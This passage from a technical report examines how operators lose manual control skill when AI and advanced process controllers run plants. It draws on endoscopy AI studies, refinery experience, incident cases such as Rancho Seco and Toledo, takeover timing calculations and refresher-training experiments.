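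Process feel doesn't fit neatly into either category, and none of the tasks in these experiments closely resembles making a few moves with long waits between them. A retention study that scored the size and timing of moves separately could show whether operators lose skill at sizing or timing first, and Henry's simulated debutaniser would have suited such a study well.

### Endoscopists who kept practising

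The best-known evidence that AI in particular erodes a professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspected growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined records from four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021, and compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

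The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had spent an average of nearly 28 years in the profession. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations performed without AI. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

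If this was skill fade, it was remarkably fast, and it happened while the doctors were still practising the skill. The software was switched on or off according to the date, so the doctors still did 648 examinations without it after it arrived, only 18% fewer than the 795 before. It is hard to believe that so small a reduction in practice made people with decades of experience lose a fifth of their skill.

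Budzyń and colleagues suggest a different mechanism, in which doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused when they have to work without it. Such a change of habit could appear much sooner than forgetting and might also disappear sooner. A board operator whose learned controller is off for one shift a week could develop the same habit and still remember perfectly well how to run the unit.

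The drop may also have little to do with AI. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may have spent less time looking for growths. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they look. She also thinks the patients before and after probably still differed despite the adjustment.

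The results from examinations with AI add to the doubt. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, down from 28.4% before they had AI, even though randomised trials have generally found that the software raises detection, by about 8 percentage points on average. Hurried examinations or lower-risk patients would explain why detection fell both with and without AI, although the difference between 25.3% and 28.4% was not statistically significant after adjustment.

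In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpreted the study more favourably. They argued that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts, and that this is unsafe only if an institution fails to preserve the skills it will need when the tool is absent or wrong. Three of the original researchers replied in the same issue that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, which trials should now test.

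A later prospective trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The trial used a slightly different measure, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, this was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI, then fell back to 36.3%. After adjustment, their final rate was no different from their starting rate.

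This is better evidence than the Polish study because each doctor went through all three phases and the researchers planned the comparison in advance. It still doesn't rule out a modest loss, since the confidence interval for the experienced doctors extends to a fall of about 5 percentage points. The third phase also lasted around a hundred examinations or more for most doctors, so anyone who was rusty for the first few would have had time to recover, and the average would hide it. A plant cannot rely on such a recovery, because the first hour after a controller is shed may be the most dangerous.

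The two studies could both be right if doctors search less carefully while AI is part of their routine and return to their old habits after it is removed. Neither gives a rate of skill fade that a process plant could use. Searching for polyps is also more like an operator's monitoring than manual control of a column.

### What refineries have noticed

Long before Henry tested the idea, people in refineries suspected that APC was eroding skill. In Control Global's *Vestiges of ‘The Right Stuff’* (2023), Rezabek describes crude towers (the large columns that separate oil into fuels) run by model predictive control, the usual form of APC. Some sites found their staff noticeably less adept at running the towers when the controller was offline. Strobhar told Chemical Processing that some companies, acting only on a gut feeling, had been turning APC off for a week at a time to keep operators in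 practice.

Chevron staff made a similar observation in *Combating Worldwide Effects of Automation on Workforce Competency* (Zugec, Burress and colleagues). They wrote that managing an automated task without active involvement often leads to systematic deskilling, and that passive monitoring can make operators less able to recognise and prevent upsets. They were explaining why Chevron had built a simulator training programme, and gave no measurements from its control rooms.

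These accounts come from people who know the work, but they would be hard to turn into a rate of skill loss because nobody recorded how well the same operators ran the same tower before APC. An engineer who has seen a tower run smoothly for years may also forget how untidy manual operation was, and blame the operators when the job was always difficult.

In Automation World's *Improving Human Effectiveness*, Strobhar said a refinery project suggested that advanced control could lower the expertise operators need. This is compatible with the complaints about skill, because a unit can need less expertise during normal running and still need as much as before when the controller fails.

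Operators have also had unplanned practice under conventional APC because it is sometimes off. *Best practices improve control system performance*, in Oil & Gas Journal, gives average APC uptime as 86% in a Shell survey and 77% in a study of ethylene plants. At those rates, four operators sharing a board equally would each run the unit without APC for roughly 300 to 500 hours a year. The base-layer loops would still be working, so operators would get more practice choosing setpoints than moving valves.

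Even the uptime figures may understate how much practice operators get at manual control. In *Switching off*, Boder, an APC engineer, describes operators who gradually tightened the limits on APC until it had no room left to optimise. The controller may have been on, but the operators were effectively choosing the setpoints again. Boder treats this as a fault to correct, and for production it is. He has also known operators to switch APC off simply because they preferred to run the unit themselves.

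A learned controller that works as well as its vendor hopes will remove most of this accidental practice. With 99% uptime, each of the four operators would get about 22 hours of manual control a year. Skill may therefore fade further under a good learned controller than it did under troublesome APC, and refineries that rely on their past experience could underestimate the problem.

Gan and Gan reach a similar conclusion with an economic model of organisations that use an automated checker alongside human reviewers. In their example, an organisation with a very informative checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5% when it first fails, because the organisation has stopped paying for routine practice. An organisation with a less informative checker detects 86.8% while it works and 75.0% when it first fails. The percentages depend on parameters that Gan and Gan chose,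 so only the direction of the difference applies to plants. Even a careful manager could stop funding practice, because it is worth less while the checker is good.

### Skill that nobody taught

According to Rezabek, the older operators on the crude towers had worked with the engineers who built the controller's models by making changes to the plant and recording how it responded. The younger operators who succeeded them had never known the unit without the controller, so they had no manual skill to lose.

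*AI as Teammate* (2026), on the training of doctors, distinguishes losing a skill from never learning it, and uses the word deskilling only for the loss. Deskilling can be detected because someone who used to pass an assessment starts to do badly. An operator who never learned to run the unit by hand has no better earlier score for comparison, so a site that looks only for changes in each operator's performance would record that person as stable.

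*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns of the same gap among users of AI software, who may never develop the basic skills they would need to take over. In a control room, how crews divide the work can widen the gap. The Chevron staff noted that upsets have become less frequent, and that a more experienced operator is likely to take the console when one occurs. This is sensible at the time, but a newcomer can spend years at the plant watching upsets without ever handling one.

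People also relearn a faded skill faster than they first learned it. The 1972 review that Gawron cites found that they typically regained their former level in fewer than half the trials they had originally needed. A newcomer has to start from the beginning, and Rezabek says it typically takes years to get to know a process. An experienced operator whose skill has faded may therefore need much less training than a newcomer with the same poor score.

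Plants also lose skill when veteran operators retire, and each veteran's skill goes all at once. *Resolving the Paradoxes of Technology and Training* (Dawson and Wolf, 2005) reported that training departments believed they had captured what operators knew, while managers at the same companies said it was "walking out the door". Control Global's *Honeywell charts path to accessible simulation training* reports that retirements were accelerating in 2026, though Honeywell sells simulators and so has a commercial interest in that claim. Automation removes the daily work through which new operators would have learned the job, and the retiring veteran may have been the only person who could teach it.

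These losses happen at very different speeds. Suppose a site has 25 board operators, all of whom can run a unit by hand when its learned controller goes into closed loop. Their skill might fade over the following weeks or months and then level off. If two of them retire and are replaced each year, 10 of the 25 operators will never have run the unit by hand after five years, and 20 after ten. A test in the first year would detect only the fading, and could reassure managers just as the larger loss was beginning. Yokkaichi's controller has been in routine use for more than four years, so about a third of a crew there with that turnover would already be newcomers.

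A company can slow this loss by making sure every new operator learns to run the unit by hand before relying on the controller. It has to start while it still employs people who can teach them.

The table lists the main evidence. "Not measured" in the loss column means that nobody tested people both before and after they relied on automation.

| Study | People | Task | Interval | Loss | Relevance to a learned controller |
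|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry, as described by Strobhar | Engineering students, number unknown | Running a simulated debutaniser | 1 to 6 weeks with APC on | About 10% after one week; accuracy from 60% to 30% after two, then level | The right task, but barely trained people and no written results |
| Arthur and colleagues | Participants in 53 articles | Many kinds | Up to more than a year | 1.4 standard deviations after a year; faster for cognitive tasks | Suggests that operators' thinking is vulnerable; gives no rate for a plant |
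| Space-vehicle experiment, in Gawron | People trained for the experiment | Continuous control and procedures | 1 to 6 months | Moderate for control until 3 months; strong for procedures after 1 | Takeover needs both, but process control is much slower |
| Carrier landings, in Gawron | 15 naval aviators | Simulated landings | 1 or 2 years | Small after one year, no more after two | Suggests that well-practised skill lasts; very small groups |
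| Casner and colleagues | 16 airline pilots | Flying a Boeing 747-400 simulator | Careers with cockpit automation | Not measured; control sound, thinking weaker | Operators rely mostly on the weaker part |
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced doctors | Finding adenomas without AI | 3 months | Detection from 28.4% to 22.4% | Real AI in daily use, but a monitoring task and possibly other causes |
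| Pedersen and colleagues | 13 doctors, 6 of them experienced | Finding polyps after AI was removed | 100 or so examinations with AI | None detected | Better design; could miss a brief loss just after removal |
| Refinery and Chevron accounts | Board operators | Running real units with APC off | Years | Not measured; staff less adept | The closest setting, but no baseline or scores |

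## Taking over when the controller is shed

An operator needs manual skill most urgently in the minutes after a learned controller drops out. Skill alone may not be enough, because the operator first has to find out what has happened while the process keeps changing. Even a crew with a good feel for the process can lose control of a unit if it spends those minutes working out which valves nobody is controlling.

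### From the shed back to normal running

A takeover starts when somebody notices that the controller is off. The change can be easy to miss because temperatures and levels may carry on as before. The only immediate signs may be the controller's status changing from on to off and perhaps a low-priority alarm. An operator who misses these will see a measurement drift off target some minutes later. The valve trends show the change earlier. If the controller adjusts a valve every minute, the valve's trend line is ragged, and it becomes straight when the adjustments stop.

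The operator then has to find out which loops are still holding a setpoint in automatic and which, if any, have dropped to manual. The DCS normally shows each loop's mode as a short label beside the reading, but the labels may be scattered over several screens. An operator who mistakes a manual loop for an automatic one will wait for a correction that the loop won't make. The opposite mistake is to adjust a flow that another loop is still controlling, and the reading then moves and creeps back.

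An operator who has only been supervising also has to rebuild a picture of the process, because they will have little of what Bainbridge called working storage. They can easily overlook the controller's last few moves. If the controller added steam five minutes before it was shed, and the column has a ten-minute dead time, the temperature will start to rise five minutes after the shed although nobody has touched anything. This looks like a new disturbance on the screen, and the operator can trace it to the controller only by checking the earlier valve trends.

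Stabilising the unit means stopping the drift, even at a level or temperature that wastes some product. The typical error is overcorrection, which appears on the trend as a slow swing, as in the steam example. Hurried operators also mistype. Bullemer and Reising (2015), in *Managing Human Reliability*, look back on interviews held in 1993 and 1994 at five plants in North America and Europe, where staff reported that wrong entries had caused some major incidents. The control systems had accepted values clearly out of range.

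Diagnosis can usually wait until the unit is steady, unless the cause, such as a leak, will keep upsetting it. Bullemer and Reising describe staff who saw faulty instruments as a leading source of abnormal situations and often found instrument faults hard to tell from real upsets. If one temperature reading jumps while the pressure and neighbouring temperatures don't change, the fault is more likely to be in the instrument than in the process.

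The last step is to return to optimising, usually by switching the controller back on. If the cause of the shed is still present, the controller will soon drop out again. If the unit's operating conditions have changed a lot in the meantime, the controller may make several large moves at once, which appear as simultaneous steps in the valve trends. Engineers can reduce this risk by starting the controller from the present valve positions and limiting the size of its first moves.

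### Why sheds tend to come at bad moments

A controller may shed for reasons unrelated to the process, such as a server restart or a failed network cable, while the unit is running steadily. But engineers also program controllers to shed when a measurement leaves its permitted range, an input looks unreliable, or the controller can no longer keep the unit within limits. A storm, a sudden change of feed or a failing pump can cause any of these, and would also make the unit hard for a person to run.

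Bullemer and Reising describe the same pattern in plants with conventional control. Operators had to intervene, often unexpectedly, when a disturbance was too severe for the control system to handle, and they had to do so more often at companies that ran equipment close to its design limits to raise production. Interviewees said the process sometimes demanded an extremely quick response and at other times a disciplined wait. An operator who has just taken over may not know which is needed. Some operators found it hard to keep up their knowledge of how to control the process when advanced control was running it. This evidence is interview testimony from the early 1990s, without measurements, but a learned controller that saves energy by running close to constraints should produce the same pattern.

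Even a unit that is rarely upset can have most of its sheds during upsets. Suppose a unit is in upset 2% of the time, and its controller is 50 times as likely to shed in an upset hour as in a calm one. In every 1,000 hours, the 20 upset hours carry as much risk of a shed as 1,000 calm hours would, and only 980 hours are calm. Just over half of all sheds therefore happen during upsets, when the unit is hardest to run. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a company shouldn't judge its crews' takeovers by the times an engineer switched the controller off for maintenance.

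### A calm shed, an upset and a mass failure

When the plant is running calmly and the base-layer loops are still holding their setpoints, a shed may leave the operator with very little to do for an hour, because the unit drifts only as the weather or feed changes. The main danger is that nobody notices the controller has shed.

When the controller is shed during an upset, the operator has less time and more to do. Other alarms can hide the one that reports the shed, and the controller's last responses to the upset may still be affecting the process. The operator may also have been watching a different part of the plant because the controller was expected to handle this one.

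When several controllers drop out together, the difficulty grows faster than the number of loops, because each valve the operator moves by hand disturbs other loops that nobody is controlling. An extreme case occurred at the Rancho Seco nuclear plant in California on 26 December 1985. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Loss of Integrated Control System Power and Overcooling Transient at Rancho Seco* describes how the system that coordinated the plant's feedwater and steam lost electrical power at 4:14 a.m. That system was conventional automation, but a group of learned controllers on one server could fail the same way.

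The control signals ranged from −10 volts (valve closed) to +10 volts (valve fully open). The Commission's training chapter *Rancho Seco Loss of ICS Power* (2008) explains that with no power the signal was zero, so valves went to half open. The main feedwater pumps slowed to minimum speed. The reactor overheated and tripped after 16 seconds. It then cooled much too fast because steam escaped through half-open valves while backup pumps sent in cold water.

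The crew took about two minutes to realise that the control system had lost power. An alarm had sounded, but the same alarm also sounded when a cooling fan failed. A chart recorder had lost power and stopped at the middle of its scale, so the operators were convinced that plenty of main feedwater was flowing, and they shut down pumps that were delivering almost none. Their emergency procedures were written for a working control system. Nobody remembered that the plant had a second set of controls for some of the steam valves. All the operators had trained on it, but only for a fire that forced them out of the control room.

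Staff went out into the fog to close valves with handwheels. The handwheel mechanism broke on one valve, and another valve had seized for lack of grease. Several people checked the power cabinets without noticing that two switches had tripped. By the time a supervisor saw them and switched them back on, 26 minutes had passed and the reactor coolant had cooled by 180°F (100°C). Restoring power unexpectedly sent the valves a signal to open fully, but the operators had already closed most of the steam and water paths by hand, and they quickly shut the rest from the control room.

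Twelve people were on shift, five more than the rules required. The investigators considered the extra staff a significant help because the crew could do several jobs at once. A company that cuts its crew because learned controllers have reduced the routine work would lose that help. The company should find out what happens to every valve when a shared server or power supply fails and when it comes back.

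### An 18-minute job in 15 minutes

Nuclear regulators have a simple method for judging whether people can act in time. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, published in 2007 as NUREG-1852, compares two durations:

time margin = time available − time required.

The time available runs from the first cue that somebody needs to act until harm would occur if nobody did. The time required covers diagnosing the problem, deciding what to do, doing it and checking that it worked. The guide was written for a different setting, actions outside the control room after a fire, but the same comparison of time available with time required applies to a board operator.

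Take a 20 m³ drum that feeds a column. When its learned controller sheds, more liquid is leaving the drum than entering it, and the level trips the unit once the drum has lost 30% of its volume. That is 6 m³. At a net loss of 0.4 m³ a minute, the crew has

6 ÷ 0.4 = 15 minutes.

The crew needs 2 minutes to notice that the controller has been shed, 3 to sort out the loops' modes, 6 to rebuild a picture of the process and 2 to increase the flow from the unit upstream. The extra liquid takes another 5 minutes to reach the drum. The total is 18 minutes, so the margin is −3 minutes. The crew finishes increasing the flow at minute 13 but would have to finish by minute 10 to save the unit.

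The crew has less time to take over if the controller is shed silently. If their first cue is a low-level alarm that sounds after the drum has lost 2 m³, five minutes have already passed, and they have 10 minutes left for the same 18-minute job.

The Commission distinguishes a feasible action, which a crew can complete in time, from a reliable one, which different crews can complete repeatedly under varying conditions. Succeeding in one attempt out of three shows only that the action is feasible. A reliable action must leave spare time for stiff valves, stress and slower crews. In 2004 a panel of experts suggested allowing twice the time a crew had taken in a demonstration. The Commission includes this factor of two as an illustration and says that it is not a requirement.

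The table shows several changes applied to the drum, with all times in minutes. The last column doubles the time people take but keeps the dead time at 5 minutes, because the delay in the pipework doesn't depend on how nervous the crew is.

| Change | Available | Required | Margin | Margin if people take twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 18 | −3 | −16 |
| A distinct shed alarm (noticing takes 0.5) and one list of changed loops (modes take 1) | 15 | 14.5 | +0.5 | −9 |
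| The same, plus a display of the controller's recent moves (picture takes 3) | 15 | 11.5 | +3.5 | −3 |
| Original displays, with the drum kept fuller by 10% of its volume | 20 | 18 | +2 | −11 |
| Original displays, with a 2-minute holding move that halves the loss | 23 | 20 | +3 | −19 |
| All the better displays and the holding move | 26.5 | 13.5 | +13 | +1 |
| Original displays, with an automatic safe park that cuts the loss to 0.1 m³ a minute within 1 minute | 57 | 18 | +39 | +26 |

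For the holding move, the operator partly closes the drum's outlet valve, which slows the fall in level at once. This is done as soon as the modes are clear, before the operator understands the rest of the unit. With the original displays, the operator finishes the move at minute 7, when the drum has lost 2.8 m³. The remaining 3.2 m³ lasts 16 minutes at the slower rate, so the total time available is 23 minutes.

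For a slow crew with poor displays, however, the holding move makes matters slightly worse. The crew gets to it at minute 14, when the drum is nearly at its trip, so it gains one minute but uses up four. A holding move has to be quick, so engineers should choose it beforehand and check that the column can tolerate it.

Better displays are cheap compared with most equipment, and some evidence suggests they save time. A table in the *Q3 2025 Issue* (2025) of PTQ, a refining magazine, cites a study by NOVA Chemicals and the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium in which better displays cut operators' time from 18.1 minutes to 10.6, or by 41%. A similar cut in the drum crew's 13 minutes of work would bring the total to a little under 13 minutes. But in the table, better displays alone don't give a slow crew enough time.

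Keeping the drum fuller also helps, though it leaves less room for a surge. A colleague could sort out the modes while the operator works out what the plant is doing, which would save 3 minutes and bring the margin to zero, but the colleague may well be busy during an upset.

If no change gives people enough time, the Commission's guide advises plants to rely on other protection. A newer American nuclear standard, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), includes requirements for deciding whether an operator may perform a safety action or automatic equipment must do it. A process company could apply the same rule to each learned controller before giving it closed-loop authority. The crew's times should come from shed drills, because desk estimates are likely to be too short. No published study appears to have timed board operators taking over from a learned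 controller.

### Safe park with working operators

A safe park is an automatic sequence that brings a unit in upset to a stable holding state. The Center for Operator Performance, which also commissioned Henry's study of skill fade, tested one with 11 working operators from a Canadian ethylene plant. *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* describes the experiment in Chemical Processing. Its authors include David Strobhar and a training specialist at an ethylene producer.

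The operators worked on a detailed simulator of the cold end of the plant, where refrigeration separates the gases. Each run began when the propylene refrigeration compressor tripped. The operator had to isolate the plant by closing valves and stopping pumps while excess gas burned at the flare. One valve stayed open when the operator tried to close it, although the screen showed it as closed, and the operator had to find it.

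Without the safe park, the job took about 120 moves, or at least one every 22 seconds or so, since no run lasted longer than 45 minutes. With the safe park, it took about 8 moves, the operators rated their workload lower, and the plant sent less gas to the flare before they found the faulty valve. The researchers also compared an alarm system that produced about 250 alarms with one that adapted to the plant's state and produced about five. The adaptive system reduced workload but left flaring about the same. Across the whole experiment, they reported reductions of 35–70% in response time, workload and flaring.

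The journal version, *Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations* (Simonson, Keebler and colleagues, 2022), lists three alarm designs and six scenarios, where the trade article has two and four. Both report 11 operators and share some authors, so the trade article probably left out the middle design, in which engineers had reviewed and reduced the alarms without making them adapt to the plant's state. The journal abstract also reports that alarm management significantly affected workload and performance, which is hard to reconcile with flaring that stayed about the same. The statistical test considered the two outcomes together, so the effect on workload may account for much of the result. Both versions report a benefit from the safe park.

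The participants were real operators using a simulator of their own process, so the experiment is more relevant to board work than most. But they knew that the compressor would trip and a valve would fail, so nobody had to notice anything unexpected. Their plant had introduced its safe park about 20 years earlier, and they averaged about seven years' experience, so most had probably never handled this trip at work without it. Some of the difference may therefore reflect a lack of practice at the 120 moves as well as the burden of making them.

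The safe park helped with a compressor trip because engineers knew in advance which valves to close. But to prepare for a learned controller shedding in unforeseen conditions, they would need a holding state that is safe from almost any starting point, and some units may not have one. The safe park must also run separately from the learned controller.

### The takeover that failed at Toledo

The fatal fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo in 2022 shows how a takeover can fail even when operators act quickly. For most of a day, operators had to run a crude tower by hand in conditions that its controls could not handle. No learned controller was involved, and the trouble did not begin with a controller being shed. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) reconstructs what the operators knew at each point.

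The evening before the fire, an operator partly closed a valve that drained water from a drum at the top of the tower and left it in manual. The water level rose to 69% and stopped because water was overflowing into the naphtha, a light petroleum liquid. Six weeks earlier the refinery had replaced the level instrument, and on the new one the overflow point read 69% instead of 100%. Nobody had explained this to the operators, so the steady reading looked harmless.

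The water upset the equipment downstream, and by the next morning a pipe had broken and one unit had shut down. The day shift struggled with the tower for hours. In the afternoon, managers discussed shutting it down or recirculating its oil without fresh feed, and decided to do neither for the time being. One of them drafted an email summary but never sent it, and the Board found no evidence that the night shift heard about these options. The night coordinator told investigators he had "never seen it operate like that".

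Soon after taking over, a night operator cut all the light crude oil from the feed, hoping to reduce the flow of naphtha. The change reached the tower about 40 minutes later and at first had the opposite effect, sending a surge of vapour upward. The level in the overhead drum rose from 65% to 89% in less than two minutes. To stop the drum overflowing into a compressor, the operators opened a valve to send naphtha to a gas plant that was out of service. They didn't know that the day shift had closed the plant's outlet, or that an open bypass led from the plant to the drum supplying fuel gas to the furnaces.

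Judging by the overhead drum's level, the move worked. About half an hour later, the fuel-gas drum began to fill with naphtha. Outdoor staff started draining it, believing the liquid was mostly water. When one of them opened a small valve at a level instrument, the reading fell to zero, which wrongly suggested that the drum was emptying. Two workers, who were brothers, released liquid onto the ground. The vapour ignited at 6:46 p.m. and killed them both. At 7:04 p.m., a board operator realised where the naphtha was coming from and closed the valve, more than 80 minutes after opening it.

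The operators stabilised one drum before they had a correct picture of the plant. They could hardly have done otherwise, because no crew can rebuild that picture in two minutes. There was far more time in the hours before. With an accurate handover, the night shift would have known about the closed outlet and the option of recirculating the oil. If a holding move had been agreed in the afternoon, they might not have had to invent one at 5:40 p.m.

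The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the flood of alarms throughout the day contributed to delays and errors. The refinery's present owner now measures alarm floods every day, according to a later update from the board. If a learned controller had been running the tower until that morning, the same operators would have had even less information, since they would also have had to work out what it had been doing.

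### Weeks by hand at Norsk Hydro

Some losses of automation last much longer than a takeover. On 19 March 2019, ransomware hit the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro, which shut down its network and servers to stop the spread. Production lines stopped at some of its 170 plants, and others switched to manual procedures (Briggs, 2019, *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*). The attack cost the company about $71 million.

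Much of the manual work was clerical. Production was not directly connected to the lost computer platform, so most factories could keep going for a while, but they had no order books or customer lists. Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack* credits a Belgian sales manager who had printed his plant's entire order book hours before the company discovered the attack. The case is therefore weaker evidence about controllers than news reports of "manual operations" suggested.

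In the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, Hydro's communications chief, Halvor Molland, said the company had automated some machines so thoroughly that nobody in the workforce had ever run them by hand. Retired employees came back and offered to help. Molland thought newspapers exaggerated when they wrote that pensioners had saved the company, but he considered the lost know-how a real problem.

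Hydro had weeks to find those pensioners, while the crew in the drum example has 15 minutes and only the people already on shift. Molland also said the company had removed "a few too many buttons" and that it made sense to put some manual controls back. A process plant can lose its manual controls too, for example if engineers remove a valve's manual controls from the operator's screen because the learned controller always moves it. Before a site relies on a manual takeover, someone should check that an operator can still move each of the controller's valves from the board, and that somebody on every shift has done it.

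## Keeping manual skill in practice

Having someone on every shift who has moved the learned controller's valves by hand does little good if they last did it two years ago. A site can keep the skill fresh in several ways, each of which exercises a different part of it. Operators can run the real unit, drill on a simulator, rehearse procedures, answer test questions or work through decisions on a tablet. The site can also build displays that help them follow what the controller is doing.

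Companies have little outside guidance on which refresher training to choose. Klostermann, Conein and colleagues (2022) note in *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* that periodic refreshers are mandatory in aviation, nuclear power and shipping, but not in some other high-risk industries. The chemical industry has no comparable standard, according to Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025) in *What should I do now?*. Klostermann's team reviewed 58 studies and found that even small refreshers slow the loss of complex skills.

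### Starting up a simulated wastewater plant

The most systematic experiments on refreshers come from Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, where Annette Kluge and Barbara Frank trained students to start a simulated plant that separates wastewater into clean water and gas. The start-up takes 11 or 13 steps, such as opening a valve to a set flow, waiting until a tank holds 200 litres, and then opening the next valve. Participants have three or four minutes and are scored mainly on the amount of purified gas they produce. They also have to report a tank level every 50 seconds, which shows whether they have attention to spare.

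In 2014 Kluge and Frank published two experiments with 68 people each. Participants were trained, had a refresher one week later and were tested one week after that, while a control group had no refresher (Kluge, 2016, in *Cognitive Readiness*). In the first experiment, some people practised the start-up again and others had to demonstrate it. Both groups kept the skill, though demonstrating it took more mental effort. In the second, people either rehearsed the steps without performing them or took a knowledge test. They remembered the procedure well but had become moderately worse at carrying it out. A site that relies on a yearly written test could therefore confirm that its operators know the start-up but miss that they can no longer do it smoothly.

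*Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2018) then compared three refreshers on three versions of the task, with 80 engineering students for each version. The fixed version always had the same 13 steps. The contingent version added a choice between two endings, depending on a heater's temperature. In the parallel version, participants also had to do a second short sequence whenever one tank became too full or too empty.

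The refreshers again came one week after training and one week before the test, and each lasted about half an hour. In the practice refresher, people started the plant four times with the manual beside them. In the skill test, people had one attempt without the manual, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on them. Symbolic rehearsal used exercises about the start-up, such as putting the steps in order, finding errors in a faulty sequence and labelling the valves on a picture of the screen.

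The table gives the average litres of gas on the first attempt at the final test and the share of possible mistakes that people made.

| Refresher | Fixed task | Contingent task | Parallel task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 207 litres, 26% | 106 litres, 35% | 294 litres, 35% |
| Skill test | 135 litres, 39% | 160 litres, 60% | 159 litres, 48% |
| Symbolic rehearsal | 113 litres, 42% | 1 litre, 60% | 157 litres, 43% |
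| None | 83 litres, 53% | 19 litres, 67% | 44 litres, 64% |
| Partial eta-squared (gas; mistakes) | 0.13; 0.18 | 0.18; 0.16 | 0.35; 0.18 |

Judging by the partial eta-squared values, the type of refresher had a substantial effect on all three tasks. Overall, people who had any refresher made fewer mistakes than people who had none, and those who practised made fewer than those who took the skill test. The contingent task was the hardest to keep up. For that task alone, the refreshers taken together did not significantly improve gas production or reduce mistakes. People who only rehearsed it symbolically averaged about 350 litres after training, but two weeks later none of them produced more than about 11.

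Practice did not fully preserve skill either. On the parallel task, the practice group's result fell from 435 litres to 294. This comparison exaggerates the loss, because the first figure is each person's best of four attempts and the second is a single cold attempt. However, an operator also gets a single cold attempt when a controller sheds to manual control.

It is hard to accept Frank and Kluge's conclusion that a skill test, because it takes less time, might be the most worthwhile refresher. By their own description, both refreshers took about 30 minutes. People practised in groups of four but took the skill test alone with an experimenter, so testing used far more of the trainer's time per person. The practice group also had four runs, while the test group had one. With an equal number of runs, the results might have favoured testing, since one unaided attempt seems to have helped a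 good deal.

The participants were novices who had learned the task in two hours, and Frank and Kluge warn against applying the results to gaps of months or years. A start-up also depends more on following a procedure than on having a feel for the process. The results are a good reason to make operators perform a takeover as well as talk through it, but they don't show how often an experienced operator needs to practise.

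### With someone watching

Operators often have to take over while other people watch. In *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019) tested 76 engineering students on the fixed start-up two weeks after training. Half had practised it four times in the week between. Just before the test, some students did a mock job interview and counted backwards in steps of 17 in front of two unfriendly assessors in white coats. The others did similar tasks without an audience.

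Students who had practised made about 267 litres of gas on their first attempt, compared with about 138 for those who had not. The effect of practice was large (partial eta-squared 0.25), while stress had no significant effect on gas production. Stress made students report the tank level less often (partial eta-squared 0.07) and practice made them report it more often (0.17), but practice did not make them less sensitive to stress. With about 19 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest protective effect.

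An operator with a plant manager standing close behind them may therefore keep controlling the column but stop checking the drum next to it. More practice would help with both tasks, but it is also worth having a colleague check the drum and asking the manager to stand somewhere else.

By the third start-up, the students without a refresher had caught up. This is a reason to schedule a few simulator runs on the morning of a planned controller outage, since they could restore much of the skill an operator has lost. Operators can't warm up before an unplanned shed, so their first attempt is on the real unit.

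Practice also made no significant difference to scores on a written knowledge test, although it had nearly doubled gas production. The students took the test after five start-ups, which probably refreshed everyone's memory, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems. It is still consistent with the 2014 experiments, which found that knowledge and performance do not always correspond.

### An hour by hand in each shift

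Bainbridge suggested in 1983 that operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. If readers found this laughable, she wrote, they would have to provide simulator practice instead. Forty years later, Strobhar suggested in his interview with Chemical Processing that an hour in a shift might work better than turning APC off for a week at a time, though he said nobody had data on how often operators would need it. He objected to the week because the lost earnings make it very expensive training, and because skill fades too soon after APC comes back on. If operators lose most of the skill they will lose within two weeks, as the students at Lamar did, a yearly week of practice leaves them rusty for most of the year.

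A constructed budget shows what the two arrangements cost. Suppose a learned controller earns $4.2 million over 8,400 running hours a year, or

$4,200,000 ÷ 8,400 = $500 an hour.

Five crews share the unit's 700 12-hour shifts a year, so each crew works 140. The table uses the full loss of $500 for each hour of manual control. The last column adds half an hour of lost earnings for each manual session, because operators need to move the unit away from its limits before they take over, and the controller needs time to bring it back afterward.

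| Arrangement | Hours by hand a year | Hours per crew | Usual gap between sessions | Cost | Cost with half an hour lost each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour in every shift | 700 | 140 | 2 or 3 days | $350,000 | $525,000 |
| One hour in every fourth shift a crew works | 175 | 35 | About 10 days | $87,500 | $131,250 |
| One week a year | 168 | About 34 | Almost a year | $84,000 | $84,250 |

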